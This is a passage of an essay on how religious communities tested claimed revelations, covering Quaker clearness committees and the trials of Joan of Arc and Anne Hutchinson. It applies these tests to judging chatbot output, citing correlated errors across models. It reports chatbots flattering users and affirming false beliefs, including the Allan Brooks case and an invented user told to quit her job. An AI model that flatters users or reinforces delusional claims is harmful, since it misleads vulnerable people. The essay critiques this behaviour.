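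By 1656 Nayler was drawing large crowds in London and had a small group of devoted admirers. When other Quaker leaders tried to restrain the group, one of its members, Martha Simmonds, sang for about an hour at a meeting and denounced the leaders as agents of the beast. Both sides wanted Nayler's support. He had always been unwilling to speak against anyone's sincere sense of a leading, so he found it hard to tell his friends they were wrong. He withdrew and became severely depressed.

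Fox visited him in Exeter prison that September, but the talks broke down, partly because Nayler's hostile followers were there most of the time. On October 24, soon after his release, Nayler rode into Bristol while his followers hailed him as the crowds had hailed Jesus at Jerusalem. According to *James Nayler's Royal Progress*, some of the women spread their clothes on the ground in front of him. Bristol's Quakers stayed away. The magistrates arrested the group and sent Nayler to London.

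Parliament tried Nayler itself, without clear legal authority, and debated little else for three weeks. *The Diary of Thomas Burton* records that on December 8 one member wanted to know "what manner of death it must be", and another replied that the House should first examine the facts. Parliament convicted Nayler of blasphemy but narrowly spared his life. On December 20 he stood in the pillory for two hours and received 310 lashes, according to the old biographical dictionary entry *Nayler, James*. A week later an executioner branded his forehead with a B and bored through his tongue with a hot iron.

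Nayler denied that he thought he was Christ. He told Parliament that God had set him up as a sign of Christ's coming, and that nothing since his birth had been so much against his will. John of the Cross had thought it a fairly good sign when a person was reluctant to take on a grand task, and Quakers too believed that the true Spirit went against a person's own wishes. But in 1658 Nayler wrote from prison that his judgement had been "taken away", and that envy of other Quakers had made him listen to his admirers. If he was sincere both times, his reluctance was weak evidence of where the leading came from.

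When the magistrates arrested Nayler, he was carrying letters from Fox and Margaret Fell, another leader, strongly urging him to leave his followers. Other Quakers had therefore judged Nayler's leading and rejected it, but they had no settled way to enforce their judgement. Fox wrote in his journal that Nayler "ran out into imaginations" (quoted in Quakers in the World's *James Nayler*). Nayler left prison in 1659 physically ruined, and Fox reluctantly forgave him.

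### John Perrot's hat

The next dispute was over a much smaller matter, whether men should take off their hats to pray. John Perrot, an Irish Quaker, had gone to convert the Pope and the Sultan and had spent three years in a Roman madhouse for it. When he returned in 1661, many Quakers admired him. Quaker men refused to take off their hats to magistrates, but they did take them off to pray. Perrot argued that a man should take his hat off in prayer only if the Spirit moved him at that moment. This followed easily from Quaker teaching, since Quakers had already abandoned fixed forms of worship, including baptism with water.

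*John Perrot* (Carroll, 1971) describes how the leaders responded. By Perrot's account, Fox argued with him into the early hours two nights in a row, repeating the same complaints. Perrot offered to answer all his critics at an open meeting, but Edward Burrough, who had converted him, refused. Fox wrote that an "earthly, dark Spirit" moved the men who kept their hats on. Other Quakers hinted that Perrot had come home alive only because he had given in to the Inquisition.

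Quaker leaders feared another Nayler, and persecution had worsened since the monarchy returned in 1660. Martin (2003) explains that Quakers began to judge whether a good or a bad spirit had moved a person, and came to treat refusal to comply with a meeting as evidence of a bad one. Someone who thought the meeting was mistaken could then hardly say so without seeming to be moved by a bad spirit. In May 1666 eleven ministers made the change formal in a letter. They wrote that those who would not submit to the church's judgement had fallen from the truth, and that Quakers should not handle books that caused division. Fox then set up a national network of business meetings.

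Carroll began his research sympathizing with Perrot and ended it convinced that Fox was basically right, though perhaps too hard on Perrot. Some oversight was probably unavoidable after Nayler's ride into Bristol, which had exposed the whole movement to punishment. But a man who prayed in his hat created very little risk, and the letter of 1666 gave meetings the same power over both kinds of conduct.

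### Barbour's five tests

Quakers also had gentler ways of testing one another. The historian Hugh Barbour drew five of them from seventeenth-century sources for a book published in 1964. Barbour, in *Five Tests for Discerning a True Leading*, a leaflet based on that book, explains each one:

- *Moral purity.* A true leading went against self-will and led to righteous conduct. This was meant to catch people who mistook their appetites for God's commands, as Quakers thought Ranters did.
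- *Patience.* Elders told people to sit with a leading for a while before acting. The delay was meant to expose self-will, which is "impatient of tests".
- *Consistency with others.* The Light should not contradict itself, either across history or among members of the group. This was meant to catch private delusions, and Barbour thinks it was probably the most important test.
- *Consistency with the Bible.* Quakers refused to use the Bible as a rule book, because that might replace direct experience of the Light. They did compare a leading with how people in the Bible had acted, so as to catch impulses that conflicted with earlier inspiration, and they let their opponents do the same.
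- *Inward unity.* A true leading drew people together, most deeply in silent worship. This was meant to catch leadings that divided the group.

Senior preachers submitted to these tests too. In 1659 Thomas Aldam and William Dewsbury sent some proposals to Fox and Burrough and asked the two men which proposals the wisdom of God in them approved.

Nayler's ride would have passed several of these tests. He said it went against his will, it copied a scene from the Gospels, and his companions seem to have felt united about it. It clearly failed the test of consistency with other Quakers, since Fox, Fell and the whole Bristol community rejected it. The result therefore depends heavily on which people a person asks. Nayler's London circle could have held a meeting, felt a deep inward unity and approved the ride.

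### The modern clearness committee

Today a Quaker with a leading may ask for a clearness committee. The American Quaker writer Parker Palmer did much to make the practice known outside Quaker circles. Only the word "clearness" seems to date from the 1660s, though Palmer's *The Clearness Committee* gives that date for the practice itself. Seventeenth-century Quakers used the word when they checked that a couple was free to marry. *Meetings for clearness*, in the British Quakers' handbook *Quaker faith & practice*, adds that some North American Quakers kept this check and broadened it.

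The blog Quaker Ranter reports a search of *Friends Journal*, an American Quaker magazine, from 1955 to 2018. The phrase "clearness committee" first appeared in 1969, in an article about helping Quakers whose belief in peace conflicted with the military draft or with their jobs. By 1982 such groups were also considering divorces, adoptions and changes of job. One magazine cannot show when people first did something similar, and a reader pointed to rules from 1806 for admitting new members. But the blogger is probably right that the modern committee's tone is recent, and it is certainly very different from the tone of the 1666 letter.

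Procedures vary. The steps below combine Palmer's instructions with those in two Quaker documents: Pacific Yearly Meeting's *Faithfulness in Action* (2009), a draft guide for Quakers in the western United States, and Gwynedd Meeting's *Clearness Committee Basic Format*.

1. *The person writes a statement.* Pacific Yearly Meeting asks for a letter of a page or two on the history of the leading and the help the person wants. At Gwynedd, the members read the statement before they meet.
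2. *The meeting chooses the members.* There are usually three to five. The person may suggest names, but the meeting's pastoral committee makes the choice, and may include someone from another meeting who knows the person or the subject. At retreats, Palmer also lets people name anyone they feel unable to work with, and keeps those people off the committee.
3. *The session begins in silence.* When ready, the person breaks the silence and explains the matter in no more than 15 minutes.
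4. *The members ask questions.* For most of the two hours they may do nothing else. Palmer forbids advice, amateur psychoanalysis and stories about what worked for somebody else. In a good question, he writes, the questioner could not possibly anticipate the answer. "What did you mean when you said 'frustrated'?" is allowed, but "Didn't you feel angry?" is not. The person may decline to answer, and nobody hurries to fill a silence.
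5. *The members may reflect back what they heard.* This happens near the end, only if the person agrees, and still without advice. In the last five minutes, they affirm the person's strengths.
6. *Everything stays confidential.* Members hand over any notes they took. Afterwards they do not discuss the matter with anyone else, or even with the person unless asked.
7. *The person takes time to think.* The group may agree to meet again. Someone who is not ready can also wait, sometimes for a long while, and ask for another committee later.

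Palmer's committee only has to help the person think. Pacific Yearly Meeting's committee must also advise the meeting on what to do, and it writes a short report. It may find that the person should go ahead, perhaps with money, a travelling companion or a letter of endorsement. It may conclude that there is no call or that the time is wrong, or it may fail to agree. If the meeting does not support the leading, the person can still go ahead, but only in their own name. The ministers of 1666 would hardly have accepted that freedom.

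Palmer's ban on advice rests on a belief that everyone has an inner teacher. "My answer is absolutely no value to you," he writes. That is reasonable to tell someone deciding whether to marry, but not someone who thinks they have broken the world's encryption, because a cryptographer's answer would be very valuable to them. Questions could still help that person, especially "Who has tried to prove this wrong?", but at some point someone has to be allowed to say that the mathematics doesn't work.

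Palmer also warns that the method is not for "extremely fragile people". Someone in a manic episode needs a doctor before a committee.

### How groups go wrong

A group may defer to its most respected members. In *The Spirit of the Hat*, G. I. published a letter in which a Quaker accused Fox and other "Leading-Men" of tyranny over the rest. The questions-only rule offers some protection because it stops a respected elder from announcing the answer. An elder can still hint at one, as in Palmer's example of a bad question, "Have you ever thought that it might be your mother's fault?" Any member, including the person seeking help, may then remind the elder of the rules, and the elder may not argue. But a shy newcomer might not dare to speak up.

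Quakers look for unity instead of voting, which puts pressure on anyone who disagrees. Modern guidance tries to ease this. Pacific Yearly Meeting tells its members not to regard a lack of unity as a failure, and lets the person with the leading keep discussing it with the meeting. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting describes testing as a discipline for the community as well as for that person, so the group should also be ready to change its mind.

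Shared error is harder to prevent. The members of a committee often have similar beliefs and have heard the same account from the same person, so they may all make the same mistake even if nobody defers to anyone else. Comparing a leading with the Bible, or inviting somebody from another meeting, adds a view from outside the group. Pacific Yearly Meeting's list of questions also covers money, skills and family obligations, which members can judge without a special spiritual sense. But people who read the same books and admire the same preachers will often agree even without divine guidance, which weakens the early Quaker view that agreement was a sign of one Spirit guiding them all.

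### Quaker statements on AI

Quaker organizations have begun to discuss AI, mostly as a matter of public policy. In November 2025 the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, approved a position on AI that seeks to safeguard "truth, knowledge, and discernment guided by the Spirit", calls for clear labels on AI products, and opposes autonomous weapons (FCNL, 2025). The statement does not cover whether a Quaker may use a chatbot to test a leading. FCNL's *Resource Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI is changing faster than governments and other institutions can wisely respond, which is awkward for Quakers because their method depends on taking time.

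The same month, the Friends World Committee for Consultation, which connects Quakers internationally, issued a statement on the use of AI. *Quakers offer AI concerns* (Hardy, 2025) reports that Quakers are using AI more and are "thinking hard about how to navigate this". Individual Quakers have also joined the discussion. *Model behaviour* (Waymark, July 2026) looks for a Quaker approach to AI, starting from the idea that "Quakers have been here before".

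Western Friend's *Quaker Discernment about Technology* gives questions that Brylie Oxley, a Quaker in Finland, drafted for a national gathering: who does the work behind a technology, who benefits, and whether it improves or degrades humanity. Oxley hopes Quaker discernment can moderate a debate between people who want to speed technology up and people who fear it. The questions are useful for deciding whether to use a chatbot, but not for deciding whether to believe what it wrote.

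### A chatbot in place of a committee

By default, a chatbot does nearly the opposite of what Palmer recommends. It answers, advises and explains, often at length, where a committee member could only ask what the person meant. It is still a tempting substitute for a committee because it is available at any hour and for as long as the user likes.

When a chatbot does ask a question, it may be a leading one. Palmer tells committee members not to get ahead of the person's own language. If a user describes some odd coincidences and the chatbot asks what they feel "called" to do, it has broken that rule. On a committee, another member could object to the question, but in a private chat only the user is there to notice it.

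The chatbot's response also depends heavily on how the user frames the story. Committee members hear only one side too, but they may have known the person for years and remember an earlier calling that came to nothing. Their meeting may also have to pay for a leading they support, which gives them a reason to think carefully before agreeing that the chatbot doesn't have.

A user can tell a chatbot to ask only open questions and give no advice. This may well help, particularly if the user has no suitable group, because a model can produce good questions. But the user can cancel the rule as soon as the questions become uncomfortable. The patience test is easier to keep to, since a user can simply close the conversation for a month. If a message included a claim that there was no time to wait, early Quakers would have taken that as a reason to distrust it.

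### Why several models are not a committee

If a user puts a claim to five chatbots and they all agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent checks. Five copies of one model are not independent. Models from different companies are better, but they still tend to make the same mistakes because they have learned from much of the same text and received similar training.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them, so shared errors may persist as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian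 Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If there are n judges, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation (r) of 0 means that you can't predict one judge's mistakes from another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make mistakes together. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their errors (how widely they scatter) by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent judges, because each judge shares some error with the n − 1 others. Dividing n by that amount gives the formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

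Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because a hundred would count as only 1.66, and no number could count as more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic but on the high side. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 models that graded other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found only 0.21 among ten models that did similar work. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts of real events. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another.

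| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's main test of 1,000 questions, a majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had been just as accurate but made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

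The correct answer in that test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 judges.

People's errors are correlated too, though less so. Kohli estimates that ten of the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent judges, compared with 1.2 for the three models. The people in these studies were strangers, but the same formula applies to five Quakers who have worshipped together for twenty years, and they may also count as fewer than five independent judges.

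Asking several models can still help. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. In the Colombian test, by contrast, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, but a user seldom knows beforehand which model is best. Disagreement may be the most useful result. When any of Kohli's nine models disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous. Disagreement among chatbots is therefore a much stronger reason to stop and check than their agreement is to go ahead.

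None of these studies tested grand personal revelations. The formula also doesn't detect a bias that all the judges share on every question. If five chatbots all flatter their users, their praise could look fully independent by this measure and still be worthless as evidence. If the user pastes the same excited conversation into each one, they will also share that starting point.

### The Human Line

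Some people who came to believe false things in conversations with chatbots now discuss the experience in a group called the Human Line. According to Michigan Public, it has around 200 members, including relatives of people affected. It began as a Reddit chat among a handful of people, including Allan Brooks, who had believed ChatGPT's claims about his mathematics. Members now talk on Discord, in text channels and weekly audio calls. At first they spent much of their time studying chatbot transcripts and learning how the models work, but now they mainly support one another. The moderators say the group does not replace therapy.

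James, a moderator from upstate New York who goes by his middle name, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI and kept the plan secret so that the company would not shut it down. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. Nobody could question him because he kept the plan secret, and a group likewise can't test a leading that a member hasn't shared.

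James values the group because members disagree with each other and don't reply instantly. He described ChatGPT as "such a frictionless environment". Brooks said that if this were a disease, "the cure is human connection". Some members who have only recently stopped believing still speak with reverence about their chatbots, which can upset members who feel they have lost a relative to one. James thinks these encounters help people who are still letting go of their beliefs, because they see where the beliefs could lead if they don't stop. Dex, a co-founder, joined after his wife said she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT. He had hoped the group would show him how to reach her, but he has given up that hope.

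This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a group can talk someone out of a false revelation. Neither of the moderators who told their stories was talked out of his belief by the group. Brooks stopped believing after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT, and James stopped while reading a newspaper article about Brooks, before he joined the group. The group seems to have helped them afterwards with shame and loneliness. People who still believe have little reason to join, and nobody has compared members with similar people who recovered alone.

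James's recovery suggests why other people's stories can help. The article described a stranger who had been through much the same thing. It contained no argument against James's beliefs about ChatGPT, and he worked out the rest himself, which is roughly what a clearness committee hopes will happen.

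## Whether the old procedures found truth or protected authority

The people who judged revelations often had a position to protect. Joseph Smith announced the revelation that silenced Hiram Page, and Quaker leaders ruled that people who defied them had been following a bad spirit. The Vatican's 2024 norms still count habitual obedience to Church authority in a visionary's favour. Christine Hayes suggests that even the oven story may have reassured rabbis who were uneasy about their own power.

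A sceptic can conclude that these tests mostly measured agreement with doctrine and obedience to religious authorities. Since a false message could pass both tests and a true one could fail both, anyone who used them to judge AI output would be applying a method for keeping order. The cases of Joan of Arc and Anne Hutchinson give this objection considerable support.

### Joan of Arc

In 1429 the English and their Burgundian allies held much of northern France, including Paris. Charles, the heir to the French throne, had not yet been crowned. Joan, a farmer's daughter of about seventeen, told him that God had sent her to defeat his enemies. She had heard voices since she was thirteen, and said they belonged to St Michael, St Catherine and St Margaret.

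Charles had churchmen question Joan at Poitiers. The register of the hearings is lost, but a summary of their advice, the *Poitiers Conclusions*, survives. According to the website that publishes it, a scribe compiled the summary later, probably in the 1450s, when Joan's supporters were clearing her name. Deborah McGrady, in History Today's *The Trials of Joan of Arc*, treats it as an early report. Because it may date from the later effort to clear her, its praise of Joan calls for some caution.

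The churchmen advised Charles not to reject Joan, but not to believe her "immediately or lightly" either. They said he should look into her life, behaviour and intentions, and ask for a sign from God. Charles kept her with him for six weeks and let clerics, soldiers, widows and others talk to her, publicly and privately. They found humility, virginity, piety and honesty in her, and no evil. Joan said she would give her sign only at Orléans, which the English were besieging. The churchmen concluded that Charles should let her go there with his soldiers.

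This was better than simply checking her orthodoxy, because Joan's good character earned her a test whose result everyone could see. But armies can relieve sieges without supernatural help, so a victory would be much stronger evidence that Joan was useful than that her voices were real. The advisers also served a king who badly needed a victory, and they gave his need as the first reason not to turn her away.

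Joan relieved Orléans in May. The poet Christine de Pizan, who supported Charles, wrote that God had sent her by a miracle, while the University of Paris, then under English control, said the devil had guided her. In September her attack on Paris failed, and the court that later tried her took the defeat as proof that God was not on her side.

The Burgundians captured Joan in 1430 and sold her to the English. In *Divina disponente*, the document that made her a saint, Pope Benedict XV (1920) puts the price at 10,000 gold francs and says that the English king, Henry VI, reserved the right to keep her if the judges did not convict her. This is her own side's account, but nobody doubts that the English wanted a conviction.

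The court at Rouen, under Bishop Pierre Cauchon, reduced its case against Joan of Arc to twelve articles. It then asked scholars whether anything in them contradicted the faith, Scripture or the decisions of the Church, according to jeanne-darc.info's *The twelve articles of accusation*. The University of Paris replied in May 1431. According to Fordham University's *The Trial of Jeanne d'Arc*, its theologians considered "the end, manner and content of the revelations, the quality of her person" and other circumstances. These are close to the questions that Jean Gerson, the university's former chancellor, had recommended in 1415. The theologians decided that Joan had made the revelations up, or that they came from evil spirits "such as Belial, Satan and Behemoth".

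The university's canon lawyers made three main complaints. They called Joan a liar because she had no miracle to show, whereas Moses had turned a rod into a serpent. They called her an apostate because she had cut her hair and wore men's clothes, and a schismatic because she would not obey the Church. None of the twelve articles mentioned that she had relieved Orléans, the sign that the examiners at Poitiers had asked for.

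The agreement of so many scholars was also weaker evidence than it seems. Those in Paris relied on the articles and on a report from three colleagues, one of whom, Nicolas Midi, had drafted the articles. In Rouen, the theologian Jean de Châtillon said that anyone who had not fully considered the matter was bound to accept the university's opinion, and several others simply adopted it.

The charge of disobedience depended on who counted as the Church. According to Benedict XV, Joan said she would submit to the pope but not to her judges, because they were her mortal enemies. The judges treated this as a refusal to submit to the Church. Members of the court also later said she had kept her clothes tied tightly in prison because she feared rape.

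On May 24, facing immediate execution, Joan signed a statement renouncing her visions, and the court sentenced her to life in prison. Within days she was wearing men's clothes again and said she had signed only out of "fear of the fire". The English authorities burned her on May 30.

Charles recaptured Rouen in 1449. Murray suggests that he then realized Joan's conviction cast doubt on his own orthodoxy, since she had led him to his coronation (*Introductory Notes to the Trial of (Rehabilitation) Nullification*). The pope appointed new judges, who annulled the trial in July 1456. They ruled that the twelve articles omitted some of Joan's words, mistranslated others and added things she had never said. The judges praised her actions but did not declare her voices genuine. They wrote that it is "most difficult to furnish a certain judgment" on revelations (jeanne-darc.info's *Concluding Document*).

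This court also shaped its evidence. In a questionnaire quoted by History Today, it asked Joan's old neighbours whether she was "suitably brought up in the faith and good morals". Her cousin testified that she spun, followed the plough and "did all that was required of women". The first court had condemned Joan partly for not behaving like a woman, and such testimony helped the second court clear her, but neither court's finding about her behaviour helps to show where her voices came from.

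The inquiry that led to Joan of Arc's canonization in 1920 addressed a different question, whether she met the requirements for sainthood. *La canonisation de Jeanne d'Arc* (Renoux, 2024) explains that these were a reputation for holiness, heroic virtue and miracles after death. Having visions did not qualify anyone. In 1901 the official who argued against her raised 95 objections, including her retraction and her leap from a prison tower. The evidence for her virtues was second-hand because she had been dead for more than four centuries. Her promoters gave witnesses a 92-page guide to where the answers were in printed histories, although the Church normally discouraged such coaching.

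Renoux found no evidence of French political interference in the case, though successive popes used its public ceremonies to comment on the Church's quarrels with the French government. Benedict XV then called the visions heavenly, although the inquiry had not needed to establish that they were.

In 1429, 1431 and 1456, the verdict on Joan of Arc suited the king who controlled the place where the judges sat. The judges cared about humility, piety and womanly conduct each time, so these criteria did little to limit which verdict they could reach.

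### Anne Hutchinson

Anne Hutchinson, a Puritan who emigrated from England to Boston in 1634, held weekly religious meetings in her house. She alleged that most ministers in Massachusetts did not truly preach salvation by God's grace alone, according to Miami University's *1637 Accounts of Anne Hutchinson* (2026). Her opponents accused her of antinomianism. EBSCO's *Transcript of the Trial of Anne Hutchinson* explains that antinomianism, taken to its extreme, is the view that human law does not bind a person whom God has made holy. Quakers faced much the same accusation twenty years later, when people called them Ranters.

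The colony's highest court tried Anne Hutchinson in November 1637. Famous Trials' *The Examination of Mrs. Ann[e] Hutchinson at the Court at Newtown* records Governor John Winthrop telling her that her meetings were not "comely in the sight of God nor fitting for your sex". American Heritage's *1637 Three Hundred And Fifty Years Ago* points out that her judges were also her accusers. She still argued Winthrop to a stalemate in the first part of the trial.

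On the second day, a member of the court asked how she knew that the Spirit had spoken to her. She replied by asking how Abraham had known that God wanted him to sacrifice his son. The deputy governor answered, "By an immediate voice," and she said, "So to me by an immediate revelation," according to the transcript published by San Francisco University High School.

Her reply was clever because the court accepted Abraham's certainty and had to explain why it would not accept hers. Puritans generally held that immediate revelations had ended with the apostles, but that would persuade only someone who already shared their doctrine. The example also gave the court a good reason to worry, since the voice Abraham heard had told him to kill a child, and a colony needs some way to deal with the next person who hears such a command. The court could have ruled that no revelation excuses breaking the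 law, and left open whether God had spoken to Hutchinson.

She then told the judges that God would deliver her from their hands, and that for what they were doing he would "ruin you and your posterity, and this whole State" (Speaking While Female). All but three voted to banish her, without waiting to see whether her prediction came true. When she asked why, Winthrop replied, "Say no more. The court knows wherefore and is satisfied" (Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*).

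Her church excommunicated her in 1638. She settled in what is now Rhode Island and later moved to Dutch territory, where Wappinger people at war with the Dutch colonists killed her in 1643.

Lawson, in *The Trial of Anne Hutchinson at Newton (1637)*, sees two threats in Hutchinson's claims. If her conscience was law, others could say the same of theirs, which might lead to disorder. Her claim to a right to counsel women in religion also threatened the men who ran the colony. The first threat was a real problem for any government, but neither had much to do with whether her revelation was genuine.

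### Alston's defence of religious tests

The American philosopher William Alston argued in *Perceiving God* (1991) that people can reasonably test religious experiences by the standards of their own religion. He began with the difficulty of proving that a basic source of belief is reliable without relying on that source. For example, people can check what they saw by looking again or by looking at a photograph, but both checks depend on their eyesight. Alston called this problem epistemic circularity and thought it affects all our basic sources of belief.

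His solution was to start with the ways people already form beliefs, which he called doxastic practices. Such a practice turns certain experiences into certain beliefs, and usually includes checks that can overrule a belief. For eyesight, one check is whether the light was good. For a Christian who seems to perceive God, a check might be whether the message contradicts Scripture.

In Internet Infidels' summary, it is reasonable to rely on a practice if it is socially established, its results do not massively contradict each other, and they do not conflict with those of better-established practices. Alston argued that Christian experience of God meets this standard, so a Christian may trust it until there is a reason not to. On this view, a bishop who compares a vision with doctrine is checking for mistakes in a way that suits the subject, much as someone looks again at a distant figure. Adams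 (1994), in *Religious Disagreement Doxastic Practices*, accepts the general approach. Adams thinks people have to rely on established practices, because they cannot step outside all of them at once, and try to remove those that are probably unreliable.

Critics have objected to the step from "reasonable to use" to "reliable". A walker with only one map may be wise to follow it, but that does not make the map accurate. *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God* (Turri, 2008) rejects Alston's argument for this step and concludes that Alston's main argument fails without it.

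Religious diversity is an even more serious problem. Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, points out that each great religion has its own established practice and its own checks. Catholics test visions against Catholic doctrine, so the visions they accept agree with it. Other religions can do the same and reach conclusions that contradict Catholic doctrine. The problem is much smaller for eyesight, because a Catholic and a Buddhist in the same room will see the same chair.

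Alston knew about this difficulty. *Placing the Burden of Proof*, a review in the New Oxford Review, calls his discussion of it perhaps the weakest part of the book. According to the review, he concluded that religious diversity does make it less rational to rely on such a practice. He still thought a believer could reasonably stay with a practice that had served them well.

That may be enough for the believer, but it gives an outsider no reason to adopt the same checks. Alston's conditions also favour old religions over new ones, such as the Quakers in 1652, who had had little time to establish anything.

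Joan's case raises a problem within a single religion. Churchmen at Poitiers and in Paris applied tests from the same tradition and reached opposite conclusions within two years. Alston could answer that the court of 1431 abused the tests and that the judges of 1456 corrected it. This is mostly right, but the worst abuses those judges found, such as altered evidence, would count as abuses in any religion. Historians can also compare the articles with the surviving record of the interrogations, so the finding does not depend on trusting the judges of 1456, whom the outcome also suited.

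### James's three criteria

The psychologist and philosopher William James proposed criteria that do not depend on any one church. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) he attacked "medical materialism", the habit of dismissing a religious experience because the person was ill. James thought the value of an experience depended on its quality and consequences, whatever its cause. He suggested judging it by its immediate luminousness, philosophical reasonableness and moral helpfulness (*Introduction to William James*, Indiana University Press).

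Immediate luminousness is how strongly an experience strikes a person. The Harvard Crimson's *William James and Religious Experience* quotes James as saying that people should rely "on our own immediate feeling primarily". They should then ask how the experience relates to their moral needs and their other beliefs.

These criteria are fairer to unusual people than the 1431 court was. Under them, a judge could not dismiss Joan just because her voices resembled a symptom or because she wore men's clothes. They are also a sensible way to decide whether a poem or a prayer is worth keeping.

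They are much weaker as tests of truth. The first relies on the feeling that Locke refused to accept as proof. The second compares the message with what a person already believes, so it is circular in the way Alston describes, with private beliefs in place of a church's doctrines. The third is a test of fruits, which a false belief can pass. A Catholic, a Quaker and a Buddhist could each have a radiant experience that made sense to them and improved their lives, so rival traditions would pass these tests too. James could accept this because he was asking about the value of religious experience, but the tests are not enough to decide whether an army should march to Orléans.

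### Safeguards that do not depend on a doctrine

The objection is strongest against two kinds of test. Orthodoxy, or agreement with correct doctrine, can be a useful test for someone who has good reason to believe the doctrine, because any message that contradicts a true doctrine is false. But it gives an outsider no reason to reject such a message. Docility, or willingness to obey, is a worse test even for insiders, because a person's obedience doesn't show whether their message is true. King Ahab's agreeable prophets were wrong about his battle, and Micaiah, who refused to go along with them, was right.

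Other safeguards rest on ordinary facts about people and evidence, which someone can accept without sharing any of the beliefs in dispute.

| Safeguard | Why an outsider can accept it | In the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | A mistake does less harm if fewer things depend on it | Massachusetts could have refused to let revelations excuse crimes |
| Disinterested examiners | People tend to favour their own side | Hutchinson's accusers judged her |
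| Early testimony | Memories fade, and witnesses influence each other | Joan's neighbours testified more than twenty years after she left home |
| Failed predictions | A prediction that fails was false, whoever made it | Joan named a place for her sign, but Hutchinson gave no date |
| Delay | Excitement fades and new evidence may appear | Charles took six weeks, while the University of Paris urged Henry VI to hurry |
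| Checks for exploitation | Somebody who profits from a claim has a reason to make it even if it is false | None of the twelve articles accused Joan of seeking money |

A good way to tell the two groups of rules apart is to ask whether people would accept a rule when their rivals applied it to them. A Puritan would not let a Catholic bishop judge him by Catholic doctrine, but he would accept a rule that no one may judge a defendant whose house he stands to inherit. Joan and Hutchinson both appealed to rules of this second kind. Joan complained that her judges were her enemies. Hutchinson insisted that the court prove its accusation first, and later asked for the reason for her sentence.

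These safeguards can still be hard to apply. Almost every learned churchman in France had a side in the war, so Joan would have struggled to find a disinterested one. Delay can also do harm, because people in a besieged city may starve while the judges deliberate. And the safeguards are better at exposing bad claims than at confirming good ones. Even honest judges with prompt witnesses and plenty of time might not have known whether St Michael had spoken to Joan.

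### The same problem with AI

A panel that judged AI output by whether it agreed with expert opinion would have the same weakness as a court that tested revelations only for orthodoxy. Both would reject any true claim that contradicted the accepted view. If an AI made 1,000 claims that contradicted the experts, for example, and 10 were right, a panel that rejected them all would be right 99% of the time but would miss all 10 discoveries.

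Judging work by whether experts agree with its conclusion can also let bad work through. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a panel that looked only at the conclusion would have approved the failed proofs along with Alpöge and Claude's. Replacing the experts with another language model might not help, since it has learned largely from what people already think.

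Expert opinion is still useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for and what to check first. If only 1 in 100 surprising claims is right, people should be slow to act on one. Unlike religious doctrine, expert opinion has often survived tests that anyone could repeat, and a new claim should have a chance to pass such tests too.

The other worry is that a company may judge its own model, and it benefits if the public thinks the model is insightful or safe. That is a reason for caution about figures such as OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania among its users, but it does not make them wrong. Companies also publish unflattering findings, as Anthropic did with the "spiritual bliss" conversations. Such findings deserve more trust than a company's praise of its own model, because the company had less reason to make them up.

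Outsiders don't have to rely as much on a company's honesty if they can repeat its tests, as they could with the Riemann proof. Conversations with chatbots are harder to judge, and people who sue a company have an interest in the outcome too. In the Michael Lines case, each side's lawyers will probably quote the messages that suit them.

History Today notes that the 1431 record of Joan of Arc's trial mostly summarizes her answers and rarely quotes her directly, and that the quotations probably include some that made her look defiant. Nobody can now recover the rest of her words, whereas a chatbot's transcript usually survives.

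## Vetting an AI-generated insight, step by step

The safeguards that people can accept without sharing a religion can be combined into one procedure. In an invented example, a bookkeeper named Ruth has talked to a chatbot most evenings for five weeks. It now tells her that they have found a law uniting physics and consciousness, that experts will resist it, and that she must leave her job to spread it. The chatbot states the law as "attention is the curvature by which the universe remembers itself".

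Ruth sets limits before she tests anything, because that will be harder once she has a result she likes. She also does the easy checks before she takes up anyone else's time.

| Step | What to choose | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim in plain words | Whether to go on, or treat the text as a poem because it has no plain version | The claim makes sense only in words the chatbot invented |
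| 2. Fix what it may not decide | Which decisions are off limits, and who could lift a limit | The user is drafting an exception with the chatbot's help |
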